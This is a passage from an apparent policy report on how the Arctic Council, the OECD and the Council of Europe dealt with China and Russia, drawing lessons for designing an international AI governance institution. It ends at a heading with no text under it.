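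China used its access unevenly. It missed some meetings, changed its delegates often, and sometimes sent experts who were wrong for the subject. These problems were visible in the Council's task forces, which are temporary groups that work on a single topic. The turnover weakens the case for socialisation, because each new delegate has to start again.

The content of China's participation is easier to judge than its regularity, because observers must report on it. Chater (2021), in *China as Arctic Council Observer*, sorted what observers reported in 2016 and 2018 into six kinds of activity:

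- sponsoring or leading a project
- contributing data, money or advice to a project
- helping informally, for instance by hosting a conference
- sending scientists to working groups and task forces
- providing a special service, such as a secretariat
- promising to do more in future.

China's activities fell into the second, third and fourth categories, as did nearly everything other observer states reported. For example, China funded a project that maps Indigenous peoples' role in the Council, and its bird experts made suggestions that went into a plan to protect migratory species. Chater concluded that China complied with the role of an observer and did not push its own foreign policy aims.

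The conclusion is plausible but the method is coarse. Chater gave each observer a 1 for a category if it reported at least one such activity and a 0 if it reported none, so one donation counts as much as ten years of shared data. A second coder checked a tenth of the documents and mostly agreed with the first, which shows that the categories are usable. But this check could not detect omissions from the reports, which governments write themselves, and China is unlikely to have reported an attempt to steer a project toward its own interests.

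By 2020, three observer states had sponsored or led projects: Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. South Korea became an observer on the same day as China, so China could probably have done more than it did. Instead, it kept a low profile, nominating experts and bringing Arctic research back to China. Its partnership with Russia played little part in its work at the Council. The Council also limited China's role. In its 2016 report, China said it had recommended more than 25 experts to Council programmes, which invited eight.

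### Did observer status restrain China?

Good conduct in meetings would matter more if China had also held back elsewhere because of its status. China's first Arctic policy paper, published on 26 January 2018, is one place to check for such restraint. Japan and South Korea had already issued such papers, but China was the largest country outside the region to do so, according to Over the Circle's *How to Define an Arctic Stakeholder?* (2018).

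In the paper, China accepts the Arctic states' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction, in nearly the words of the Council's criteria. That might reflect the Council's influence, but the phrase is standard in the law of the sea and China could have used it anyway. China also asserts that non-Arctic states have rights to do research, sail, fish and lay cables in parts of the Arctic Ocean. International law grants them such rights on the high seas, so the paper broke no promise that China had made as an observer. The paper also calls China a "near-Arctic state", a term that has no legal meaning and that the United States rejects. China's northernmost point is roughly 1,450 kilometres from the Arctic Circle (Fulco 2026, *China, Russia Deepen Arctic Cooperation In Challenge To US*, Radio Free Europe).

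China accepted a firmer limit in October 2018, when it signed an agreement to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean for at least 16 years while scientists study the stocks. It negotiated the agreement outside the Council, as one of ten equal parties. The concession was small, because nobody fishes there commercially yet. Still, the restriction is binding, and eleven years of attending Council meetings, first as a guest and then as an observer, had not led to one.

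China's research is harder to interpret. In July 2026 it sent four research ships to the Arctic at once for the first time. They passed through the United States' exclusive economic zone, where foreign ships may sail freely but need consent to do research, and the US Coast Guard followed them. In January, Alexus Grynkewich, the American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe, had said of Chinese research, "They're not studying the seals and the polar bears." He believes the ships survey the seabed to help counter NATO's submarines. The same depth measurements can serve climate science and navigation, so the instruments on board do not reveal the ships' purpose.

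In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers flew a joint patrol near Alaska, and later that year the two navies patrolled the Arctic Ocean together for the first time. In October 2026 the two governments announced plans to build polar vessels together and increase freight along Arctic routes. Jo Inge Bekkevold, a Norwegian defence researcher, told Fulco that the joint patrols might have more to do with China's ties to Russia than with a wish for a military presence in the region. He added that China also wants to watch American forces in Alaska.

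The reassuring interpretation is that China joined an institution whose rules it could accept and has followed them. The Arctic Institute's *How We Learned to Stop Worrying About China's Arctic Ambitions* (2014) objected early on to simplistic predictions of conflict in the Arctic, and Chater's findings on China's reports support this view. A more suspicious interpretation is that China behaves well at the Council because it would gain little by behaving badly there, and that it pursues its larger aims through ships, investments and ties with Russia.

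Both readings fit the facts, because they mostly describe different activities. There is fairly good evidence that China has kept the Council's rules, but little evidence that the rules restrained it. Evidence of restraint would be a case in which China gave up something valuable to protect its seat, or at least one in which a member had to stop it. Chater found no sign that, up to 2021, any member had needed to block a Chinese request. China's military cooperation with Russia lies outside the Council's mandate, so the reviews of observers offered no obvious way to challenge it.

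China did meet firm limits in the Arctic, but individual states imposed them directly. Chinese firms tried to acquire three airports and an abandoned naval station in Greenland between 2016 and 2018, and Denmark blocked the deals under American pressure. Russia also controls much of China's access to Arctic projects and long distrusted Chinese interest in the region.

Observer status did not bring China much visible trust. The Council's members have given China no new rights since 2013, and the Council's rules leave them few to give. In 2019 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that China's status was "contingent upon its respect for the sovereign rights of Arctic states". Stephen and Stephen doubted that observer status had been enough to satisfy China.

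### The pause of 2022

In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Canada and the United States stayed away from a task force meeting in Moscow in protest, but the Council's other work went on. Russia held the rotating chair when it launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and on 3 March the other seven members announced that they were pausing their participation in the Council.

They could not suspend Russia as the FATF later did, because the Council makes all decisions by the consensus of eight, including Russia. Refusing to meet was the main sanction they had. It also stopped work they valued themselves, and Balton and Haig describe how they restored it in stages:

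| Date | What resumed |
| --- | --- |
| June 2022 | Projects without direct Russian participation, roughly 60% of the total |
| September 2023 | Working group activity with Russia, in writing only |
| 2024 | Regular working group meetings, online only |
| May 2025 | New projects, the first since the invasion, in a two-year plan of 41 |

Norway made much of this possible. It took over the chair in May 2023 after discreet talks with Russia, and then negotiated the new arrangements with each side. Ministers and Senior Arctic Officials have still not resumed regular meetings with all eight countries.

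Observers returned to some working group activities in 2024. When the groups met in person, observers contributed actively and talked to delegates between sessions, but they can do little of either online. The Council's secretariat, which kept them informed, has also lost funding. China has kept its formal status but lost much of the contact that made it useful.

Balton and Haig want the working groups to meet in person again. They point out that Western officials already meet Russians elsewhere, including every year under the Arctic fishing agreement. Their best argument is that researchers cannot reliably model permafrost thaw without measurements from Siberia, which satellites cannot fully replace. Western governments have resisted because they see closer contact as a concession that would make the war seem normal. The proposal seems reasonable, since technical meetings would carry less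 of that risk than a ministers' meeting, but it also depends on Russia. Russia has stopped paying its share of the secretariat's costs, and in 2023 it left a similar regional body, the Barents Euro-Arctic Council.

The Western members have also quarrelled among themselves. When Denmark took over the chair in 2025, the Trump administration objected to any direct mention of climate change in the joint statement. *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation* (Ophaug, 2026) reports that President Trump has also said the United States should acquire Greenland, whose foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, now leads the Danish chairmanship.

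The Council turned 30 in September 2026 with much of its activity still frozen, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. China has continued to seek Arctic partners one at a time. After the Chinese and Icelandic foreign ministers met in Beijing in late October, China's statement named the Arctic as an area for closer cooperation, while Iceland's emphasised the war in Ukraine (Eye on the Arctic's *China-Iceland meeting* (2026)).

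Russia's foreign ministry said that month that it wanted the Council's full work restored, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. On 5 December Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at a Moscow university, told Sputnik's Chinese service that the Council was the only multilateral platform still linking all eight countries, but that real dialogue there was very unlikely to restart soon. She said this was not Russia's fault, but the other seven had stopped meeting Russia because it invaded Ukraine.

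## The OECD: taking part topic by topic without joining

China cannot become a member of the Arctic Council, however well it behaves there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by contrast, has treated China as a possible future member since 2007. China has never applied, and instead takes part in the OECD's work on subjects that interest it.

The OECD is a group of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, that compares its members' policies and writes common standards on subjects from tax to chemicals. Committees of national officials handle most of this work. A country outside the OECD can join a single committee, or adhere to a single standard, without accepting the rest.

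### Three statuses, one committee at a time

The OECD (2022) uses the term Partners for non-members that take part in its committees. A Partner has one of three statuses in each committee it takes part in, so a country could be an associate on tax, an invitee on trade and absent from the work on aid.

| Status | Attendance | Part in the committee's decisions | Bound by the results | Annual fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
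| Invitee | Single meetings, or parts of them | None | No | None |
| Participant | All meetings except confidential items; may propose agenda items | None | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes |
| Associate | Nearly everything; may sit on the bureau that steers the committee | Full | Yes, unless it states otherwise | Yes, often higher |

To become an associate, a country must pass an assessment of its policies and adhere to the legal instruments the committee names. Committees can add their own conditions. For example, in a project that surveys public trust in government, the OECD requires associates to commit to democratic governance and to publish their results. This values test applies only to that project, so a country that would fail it can still join the work on steel.

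OECD members control which non-member countries take part. The OECD's Council, where every member must agree, approves each committee's list of Partners. If a country applies on its own initiative, one member's objection within 15 days is enough to reject the application. The rules are easier for five Key Partners: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. A committee can make any of them an invitee or participant and only has to inform the Council.

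The rules mildly encourage moving countries to higher statuses. A committee that has invited the same country for four years without proposing it as a participant must explain why. But countries can also keep the same status. Argentina and Brazil accepted participant status in the investment committee in 1997, and the OECD still listed them as participants 25 years later.

Countries can also adhere to an OECD standard without sitting on any committee. Kazakhstan, another non-democratic state, adhered to the recommendation on public integrity in 2026. The OECD reviewed Kazakhstan's system first, according to Kabar's *Kazakhstan joins OECD Recommendation on Public Integrity* (2026).

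### What full membership requires

The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) describes how countries become full members. The Council decides whether to open talks, adopts a roadmap of the reviews a candidate must go through, and then decides whether to invite it to join. Before opening talks, members consider factors including the country's record in OECD committees, whether it has completed a peer review, and its progress towards joining the OECD's anti-bribery convention. They also consider its commitment to democracy, the rule of law and human rights, using outside indicators such as Transparency International's corruption index.

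The framework sets no minimum standard for any of this, and members decide by their own judgement. Davis (2016) argues that this informality lets members tighten or relax the requirements as they like, and finds that income, democracy and geopolitics all correlate with earlier entry. The values test also applies only when a country joins. Türkiye has been a member since the OECD was founded in 1961, although V-Dem classifies it as an electoral autocracy.

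Davis describes entry as partly applicants selecting themselves and partly members screening them, and uses case studies of Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the Czech Republic to show how the prospect of membership motivated reform. All four joined, so evidence of what happens when a candidate fails has to come from other cases, such as Russia's.

### Russia's unfinished accession

In May 2007 the Council opened accession talks with Russia, Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia, and all but Russia have since joined. Russia's roadmap, the OECD's *Feuille de route pour l'adhésion de la Fédération de Russie* (2007), required a commitment to pluralist democracy and treated membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as essential. Russia did not join the WTO until August 2012, and its democratic credentials were already doubtful when the talks began. The members evidently hoped that the process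 would bring it closer.

Russia had to state its position on every substantive OECD instrument. It could reject an instrument or accept it outright, with reservations, or with a deadline for changing its laws. Twenty-two committees and working groups would then judge its policies. By January 2014, seven had given a favourable opinion, and the rules on foreign investment remained an obstacle.

On 12 March 2014, as Russia was taking over Crimea, the OECD (2014) postponed Russia's accession talks, which never resumed. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the OECD (2022) ended the accession process and moved to close its Moscow office. In March the OECD (2022) suspended Russia and Belarus from all its bodies.

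*Russia* (Vaziakova, 2015), a paper for the OECD's economics department, gives a rough measure of how far Russia had followed OECD advice by then. It checks what the government had done about the recommendations in the OECD's economic surveys of the country, which began in 1995. Russia had substantially carried out 4% of them, made substantial progress on another 29%, and made some progress on 44%. Its record was mixed on 3%, and it had taken no significant action on 20%.

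Those figures suggest real but shallow reform. Russia cut the number of activities that needed a government licence from 82 to 49, for example, in line with advice to reduce officials' opportunities to demand bribes. The OECD also wanted foreign and domestic investors to compete equally for government contracts, but a 2013 law let the government restrict purchases of imported goods to stimulate the domestic economy. Most of the survey recommendations were not conditions of membership, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the accession talks.

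Lachowicz (2016), in *Russia and the prospect of OECD membership*, credits the talks with far-reaching changes to Russian regulation, but argues that the country's norms and values did not change. Lachowicz also thinks the OECD would have suspended the talks sooner or later even without Crimea. That is plausible, because six years of talks had produced only seven favourable opinions, but nobody can test it.

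### Ten years of bribery reviews

The Anti-Bribery Convention is a better test of whether the OECD changed Russian practice. It requires states to punish their own companies and citizens for bribing foreign officials to win business. A government gains little at home from prosecuting its exporters, so a serious effort to do so would be hard to explain without outside influence.

The prospect of joining led Russia to pass a law against foreign bribery, which President Dmitry Medvedev signed at the beginning of May 2011. The OECD (2011) invited Russia to join its Anti-Bribery Convention later that month, and Russia became the 39th party on 17 April 2012, according to the OECD (2012). Russia also joined the Working Group on Bribery, where the parties review one another. A country under review cannot veto the findings, and the group publishes every report.

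In October 2013 the group made 50 recommendations in its second review of Russia, according to the anti-corruption website anticor.world. The most basic problem was that Russian law punished paying a bribe to a foreign official but not offering or promising one. The law also kept a defence of "effective regret", which can spare people who report a bribe they have paid. Three years later the OECD (2016) was still asking for changes on both points, as well as stronger rules on companies' liability and on confiscating assets.

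The pressure increased slowly. The OECD's *Russia must make fighting international bribery a priority* (2017) said the group would start preparing to send a high-level mission unless Russia made key changes by March 2018. The mission reached Moscow in April 2019. By then Russia had gone seven years without investigating or prosecuting any foreign bribery cases, according to the OECD's *Russia must urgently step up fight against foreign bribery* (2019).

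During the visit, Russian officials reported that they had begun their first investigations, which the group found encouraging. In the OECD's *Russia is ready for its Phase 3 evaluation* (2019), the group offered to go ahead with the next review if Russia extended the offence to offers and promises by October 2020 and removed two defences. Russia had fully met some of the earlier recommendations, but it did not meet this condition. The group suspended the review in October 2021, according to the OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation*.

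This was a strange penalty, because by failing to fix its law, Russia delayed a review of how it enforced that law, which was its weakest point. The group's other tools were extra reports, public criticism and visits, none of which did Russia much harm. The biggest reward on offer, OECD membership, had been out of reach since 2014, but Russia had not fixed its law while membership was still available either.

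Full members also ignore the group for years at a time. The OECD (2022) lists a high-level mission on Türkiye in 2021, so slow compliance is not limited to countries outside the OECD or those that have lost hope of joining.

Since its suspension in March 2022, Russia has remained a party to the convention but has not attended the group that monitors it. The FATF's suspension was better designed because it left Russia answerable to its regional body.

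### What China accepted and what it declined

China has worked with the OECD since 1995 and has been a Key Partner since 2007. According to the OECD's *Active with China*, it takes part in eleven significant bodies and projects as a member, associate or participant, and adheres to seven legal instruments. In 2015 China joined the Development Centre, which studies policy in developing countries (ECG, *China signs cooperation agreements with OECD and joins OECD Development Centre*, 2015).

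China has participated most in the OECD's work on tax. The OECD and the G20 ran a project against "base erosion and profit shifting", in which multinational companies book their profits in low-tax countries where they do little business. China had lost a lot of revenue this way. China and the other G20 countries outside the OECD joined the project as associates and helped write the rules, on the "equal footing" that Chinese diplomats ask for elsewhere.

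The resulting standards include a minimum protection against treaty shopping, where a company routes income through a country just to benefit from its tax treaties. China had more than 100 tax treaties, and renegotiating them one by one would have taken decades. Governments therefore wrote a multilateral convention that amends an existing treaty when both parties to that treaty list it. China signed the convention in 2017 and ratified it in May 2022.

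The peer reviews show the effect. In one edition of the OECD's *China (People's Republic of)*, reviewers found that only four of China's 102 tax treaties met the minimum standard. In a later review, the OECD counted 60 of 105. Most of the increase came from a single ratification, but the treaties did change, and anyone can read them. Bringing some of the remaining 45 up to the standard also depends on the other country.

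China made a second commitment in December 2015, when it became the 77th jurisdiction to sign an agreement to exchange bank account information automatically, with exchanges to start in 2018 (BFSB's *China Signs Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2015)). This too suits a government that wants to find money its citizens have hidden abroad.

China has been less flexible where the tax rules touch on secrecy. Large multinationals must report their revenue, profit and tax for each country where they operate. China meets most of this standard, but it exempts information related to national security. In the 2017/2018 review, the other countries asked China to clarify the scope and legal basis of this exemption, and the OECD repeated the request in a later review because China had not done so. An AI institution should expect the same problem, since a Chinese developer could withhold almost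 any test result under an undefined national security exemption.

China has stayed out of several other areas:

- **Bribery.** China was still outside the Anti-Bribery Convention when the Working Group reported on 2021. It had made foreign bribery a crime in May 2011, the same month as Russia, but it has no OECD examiners asking how many cases it has brought.
- **Export credits.** An OECD arrangement limits the loans and guarantees with which governments help their exporters. China, one of the largest lenders, does not take part. It negotiated with the United States and others over separate rules from 2012, but those talks stopped in 2020 without an agreement.
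- **Aid.** Members of the OECD's aid committee report their spending under a common definition and review one another. The committee has set conditions for associates from outside the OECD, in the OECD's *DAC Enlargement and Accession* (2023), but China has not joined. It describes its own aid as cooperation among developing countries, to which it thinks rich donors' rules should not apply.

China's self-interest explains most of these choices. The tax standards bring in revenue, while the rules on bribery, export credits and aid would limit how China wins contracts and influence abroad. The reviewers' unanswered question about national security is also consistent with self-interest.

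### The AI Principles and who has adhered to them

In May 2019, the OECD adopted its AI Principles, which it describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in 2024, calls for developers and users of AI to respect human rights and democratic values, and for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding. An OECD committee must report periodically on how the Principles are working overall, but no country has to undergo a review of its own.

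All OECD members adhere to the Principles. The OECD (2024) listed eight non-member adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, when Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported ten non-member adherents.

The reference to democratic values in the OECD's AI principles has not kept away non-democratic states such as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. In June 2019 even China's Xi Jinping joined the other G20 leaders in welcoming a set of AI principles that was drawn from the OECD's and kept the phrase about democratic values.

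There is little sign that adhering to the Principles changed what these states do. Egypt was the first Arab and African country to adhere, in 2021, and the OECD later published a review of how it applies them. Accepting such a review is useful, and others can check that a state has done so. But Egypt's national AI strategy dates from 2019, before it adhered, and its 2026 guidelines on trustworthy AI are non-binding, according to the OECD.

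Saudi Arabia has submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's public AI policy database, the third-largest contribution of any country, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). Outsiders can now read what the Saudi government says it will do, though the list doesn't show whether anyone follows the policies.

### A partnership of shared values admits Saudi Arabia

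The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a G7 initiative hosted by the OECD. Its founders described it as a group committed to human rights and shared democratic values. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI work. The merged partnership brought together the OECD's 38 members and six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union also takes part. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, raising the total to 46 countries, according to the OECD.

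| State | AI Principles | GPAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | Adhered in 2021 | Not a member |
| Saudi Arabia | Adhered in June 2025 | Member since February 2026 |
| Singapore | Adhered by December 2023 | Member |
| China | Has not adhered; welcomed the G20 version | Not a member |
| Russia | Has not adhered; welcomed the G20 version | Not a member |

Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined GPAI eight months after adhering to the Principles. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presented this as part of the kingdom's effort to shape global AI governance. GPAI's members may have good reasons to admit it, such as its investment in data centres. But they can no longer say that shared democratic values distinguish GPAI's members from China. It would be more accurate to say that GPAI admits states its members are willing to work with.

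The OECD also collects information directly from companies. In February 2025 it launched a reporting framework based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Developers of advanced AI answer the same questions about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but no leading Chinese developer did. A company can take part without its government joining anything, so this would be one of the easiest places for a Chinese developer to start.

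### Bundling within a topic

Critics of this kind of participation can argue that states choose what they would have done anyway. Russia's bribery law and the AI Principles largely support this argument. Russia passed the law required for admission but barely enforced it, and the Principles demanded so little that adhering to them is weak evidence of anything.

China's tax treaties are a partial exception. China wanted to stop treaty shopping before it joined the project, so the OECD did not change China's aims. But China could not have fixed dozens of treaties quickly by itself. It needed other governments to adopt the same wording at the same time, and the convention provided that. Governments that already share an interest can therefore gain from an institution, as long as it gives them specific tasks and someone checks whether they have done them. China and the United States might share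 an interest in preventing terrorists from using AI to make weapons.

The tax work also limited how selective a state could be. Countries that join the framework for carrying out the profit-shifting project must accept all four minimum standards and peer review of each. China could not receive the reports that help its tax inspectors while rejecting the rules on treaty abuse. An AI institution could copy this by making access to shared test methods depend on reporting serious incidents.

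How many obligations to bundle together is a matter of judgement. Russia's roadmap tied membership to 22 reviews, most of which Russia never completed. If an AI institution combined incident reports, inspections and limits on training into one package, China would probably stay outside, as it has with the export credit rules.

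## The Council of Europe: Russia admitted before it met the conditions

The OECD negotiated with Russia for years but never admitted it. The Council of Europe did so in February 1996, less than a year and a half after its own legal experts had reported that Russia did not meet the entry standard. Russia remained a member for 26 years, long enough to test the claim that a state improves faster inside an institution than outside it.

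Ten western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers represents the governments and makes the decisions. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on each applicant and can restrict a delegation's rights in the Assembly. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against member states, including complaints from individuals. Its judgments are binding, and the Committee of Ministers checks that governments carry them out.

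The Council of Europe cannot avoid a values test, because it exists to promote the rule of law and human rights and its statute requires every member to accept them.

### Guests of the Assembly

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe created special guest status, a step below membership, in May 1989, as communist rule in Eastern Europe was weakening. Its *Special guest status with the Parliamentary Assembly* (1989) allowed a non-member's parliament to send up to 18 delegates, as many as the largest members have. They could attend full sessions, and committee meetings if invited, but could not vote. Each delegation had to reflect the range of opinion in its parliament, and the Assembly decided at the start of every session whether to renew the delegation's credentials.

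Guests were also supposed to apply the main UN human rights covenants and the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East-West agreement that covered human rights. The Assembly was not strict about this. According to European Sources Online, it gave guest status at once to the parliaments of Hungary, Poland, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

Because the status belonged to parliaments, opposition politicians came to Strasbourg as well as government supporters. This widened the contact only for countries that had an opposition in parliament. A Chinese delegation chosen the same way would offer much less political variety.

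### Admission by forecast

Russia's parliament became a special guest in January 1992, and Russia applied for full membership that May. The Committee of Ministers told the Assembly that the governments already agreed to admit Russia once it met the conditions. In October 1993 President Boris Yeltsin ended a constitutional dispute by ordering tanks to shell the parliament building.

Four legal experts visited Russia for the Assembly in the early summer of 1994. They inspected jails and met officials, judges and journalists. They saw progress, especially in press freedom, but concluded that Russia did not meet the Council's standards on democracy, human rights or the rule of law. The Independent reported that the experts had found Moscow "unfit for membership". That December Russia sent its army into the breakaway republic of Chechnya, and in February 1995 the Assembly froze Russia's application.

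The freeze ended in September, after less than eight months, when the Assembly accepted that Russia was now seeking a political solution and investigating reported abuses. In *Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (1996), the Parliamentary Assembly condemned Russia's recent use of force in Chechnya but still recommended admission. Under the statute, an applicant must be able and willing to meet the standard. The Assembly found Russia "clearly willing" and predicted that it would be able "in the near future".

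The vote on 25 January 1996 was 164 to 35, after intense lobbying by Western governments and the Kremlin, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Criticized but Admitted to Council of Europe*. Russia joined on 28 February and accepted 25 commitments, many of them with deadlines. Its record on some of the main ones was mixed:

| Commitment | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratify the European Convention on Human Rights | February 1997 | In force for Russia in May 1998 |
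| Stop executions | Day of accession | Executions continued until August 1996 |
| Ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime | February 1999 | Signed in 1997, never ratified |
| Withdraw its army from Moldova | October 1997 | Troops remain |
| Pass a law on alternative military service | None | Passed in 2002 |
| Settle disputes with other states peacefully | None | Wars with Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine from 2014 |

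Not all the governments that would have to enforce this list liked it. In a parliamentary answer in February 1996, a British minister complained about the Assembly's "growing list of conditions" (Hansard, 1996). The minister expected governments to judge compliance by a broad political assessment rather than in detail. A new member reading this answer would have had little reason to treat the deadlines as firm.

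### The case for early admission and the case against

Supporters of admission acknowledged that Russia was not ready. David Atkinson, a British member of parliament who helped prepare the Assembly's opinion, called the decision a political judgement. He told the House of Commons that Russia was more likely to reach the standard as a member than if the Council kept it "out in the cold" (Hansard). The timing of Russia's elections also mattered. Communists and nationalists had done well in the parliamentary election in December 1995, and few people expected Yeltsin to win the presidential election the following June. Yeltsin warned that a refusal would weaken Russia's democrats.

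The Council also had its own reasons to admit Russia. The European Union was expanding into the Council's field, and admitting Eastern European states offered the Council a new purpose. Former Soviet states were preparing their own human rights convention, which gave Russia a weak alternative to membership. And the Council had admitted Romania in 1993 despite similar doubts, so refusing Russia would have looked inconsistent.

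Peter Leuprecht, the Council's deputy secretary-general, called the policy "therapeutic admission" and resigned in protest at the decisions to admit Russia and Croatia. He argued that the Council had most influence over a country before admitting it, and that therapy works only if the patient consents. Supporters were relying on Russia's reformers to stay in power, and Leuprecht objected that the Council would have little to fall back on if they didn't.

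### What improved

The moratorium on executions is the clearest success, although Russia broke its promise for about five months before keeping it. In 1999 Russia's Constitutional Court barred death sentences until jury trials were available in every region. When that condition was about to be met in 2009, the court extended the ban and cited Russia's signature of the Council's protocol. This is good evidence of the Council's influence, because the judges relied on the commitment at a time when opinion polls showed wide support for the death penalty. The Cornell Center on the Death Penalty Worldwide's *Russian Federation (Russia)* shows that the criminal code still lists crimes punishable by death.

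The Council treated Belarus the opposite way. The Assembly suspended the country's guest status in 1997 and voted in 2009 to restore it only after a moratorium on the death penalty, according to UDF.by's *PACE to restore Special Guest status only if moratorium on death penalty* (2009). Withholding this modest status did not stop Belarus from executing people. But two countries are too few to support a general conclusion, and Yeltsin's government wanted to join far more than Belarus's did.

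Russia also rewrote much of its law. In 2001 it passed a code of criminal procedure, prepared partly with advice from Council experts, that gave judges instead of prosecutors the power to hold suspects before trial. The experts had criticised this area of the law in 1994. The code came five years after admission, which is some evidence that the Council kept some influence over Russia after it joined.

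The largest change after Russia joined was that Russians could take their own government to an international court. By the end of 2021, the European Court of Human Rights had received almost 192,000 applications from Russia, more than from any other country, according to its *Overview 1959-2021* (2022). The court rejected or struck out about 167,000 of them, but the applications still gave outsiders detailed evidence about Russian prisons, police and courts that the government would not have volunteered. AI safety institutions have no comparable channel for reports from people inside a laboratory, and employees in China would run serious risks by using one.

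Anatoly Burdov's experience shows what the European Court could do and how long it took. Burdov had worked on the clean-up after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Russian courts ordered the state to pay him compensation, but it didn't. In 2002, in its first judgment against Russia, the European Court ruled in his favour. In 2009 he won again on the same complaint, and this time the Court ordered Russia to create a remedy for everyone in his position. Russia passed a compensation law in 2010, and the Committee of Ministers accepted it the next year. The law provided what the Court had specified, so it is hard to doubt the Court's influence.

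The Council of Europe's *Main Achievements in Member States* lists 63 such problems that the Committee considered resolved, though some were resolved only in part. For example, the list includes the blanket ban on prisoners voting, which remains in Russia's constitution. The Committee closed that case after Russia introduced a new kind of sentence that let some inmates vote.

### What Russia left undone

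By the end of 2022 the European Court of Human Rights had delivered 3,500 judgments on Russia. It found at least one violation in 3,317 of them and none in 121. Despite the new code, the most common violation was of the right to liberty, in 1,494 judgments. The total partly reflects Russia's size and lawyers' growing familiarity with the Court. It is more significant that the Court kept finding the same faults in arrests, trials and prison conditions for twenty years.

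The Committee of Ministers closes a case when the government has compensated the applicant and dealt with the cause. By March 2021 it had received 3,056 Russian cases and closed 1,259, according to the Council of Europe's *Country Factsheet* (2021). Later figures come from the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers 2025*:

| Year | New Russian cases | Closed | Open at year's end |
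| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 281 | 385 | 1,585 |
| 2019 | 240 | 162 | 1,663 |
| 2020 | 218 | 92 | 1,789 |
| 2021 | 267 | 133 | 1,942 |
| 2022 | 413 | 3 | 2,352 |
| 2023 | 214 | 0 | 2,566 |
| 2024 | 301 | 0 | 2,867 |
| 2025 | 158 | 0 | 3,025 |

Of the 3,025 cases against Russia still open at the end of 2025, 1,994 became final before its expulsion, so most of the backlog dates from its membership. An open case can involve partial compliance, such as paying the victim without changing the law. But Russia's unpaid awards exceed €3 billion. Much of that is probably a single award of almost €1.9 billion to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state broke up.

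A 2015 law let Russia's Constitutional Court forbid compliance with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that it found contrary to the Russian constitution. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that Russia need not pay the compensation the European court had awarded in the Yukos case.

Russia also obstructed the European Court's work for other countries. Protocol No. 14 to the Convention would let a single judge reject hopeless applications, freeing other judges for serious ones. Every member had to ratify it, and from 2006 to 2010 Russia was the only one that had not, although about a quarter of the pending cases came from Russia. Gnomon Wise, a Georgian research institute, interprets this as retaliation for an earlier sanction. That is possible, but Russia also disliked the Court's rulings on Chechnya and Moldova. In 2009 the other members got around the veto with a temporary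 protocol that applied only to states that accepted it.

The wars were a far more serious breach. Russia fought Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, though both countries were fellow members. Membership evidently did not restrain Russia on questions its leaders considered vital.

### How withheld dues reversed the pressure

In April 2000 the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights over the second war in Chechnya. It restored them in January 2001, although the war continued. The Committee of Ministers imposed no sanction, so Russia kept its vote in the Council's decision-making body. The Assembly didn't suspend Russia's voting rights after the war in Georgia.

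In April 2014 the Parliamentary Assembly again suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights, this time over Crimea, and also barred the delegation from the Assembly's leading bodies and from election observation. The delegation walked out, and from 2016 Russia stopped submitting credentials. In mid-2017 the Russian government stopped paying its contribution to the Council, about €33 million a year or roughly 7% of the budget, and said it would resume payment when its delegation had its full rights back.

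The sanction was now hurting the Council more than Russia. Staff faced job cuts, and Russian officials questioned the authority of judges whom the Assembly had elected without Russian votes. Under the Council's rules, Russia could be stripped of all representation after two years of arrears, so by June 2019 the members had to decide whether to risk losing Russia.

The Assembly gave way, voting 118 to 62 to change its rules so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer take away its right to vote or speak. The Russian delegation returned while Russia still held Crimea, Ukraine's delegation walked out, and Russia resumed its payments.

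The decision was defensible because more than 140 million people would have lost access to the Court if Russia had left, and some Russian human rights activists wanted a compromise for that reason. But Russia learned that it could get a penalty lifted by withholding money. The Council had made the mistake of depending on funds from a state it might need to punish. An AI institution could avoid this by limiting any one member's share of the budget and holding reserves to cover a lost contribution. It could also make the return of suspended rights depend on a specified change in conduct, which would make it harder for a member to regain them by withholding money.

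### Expulsion and its cost to Russians

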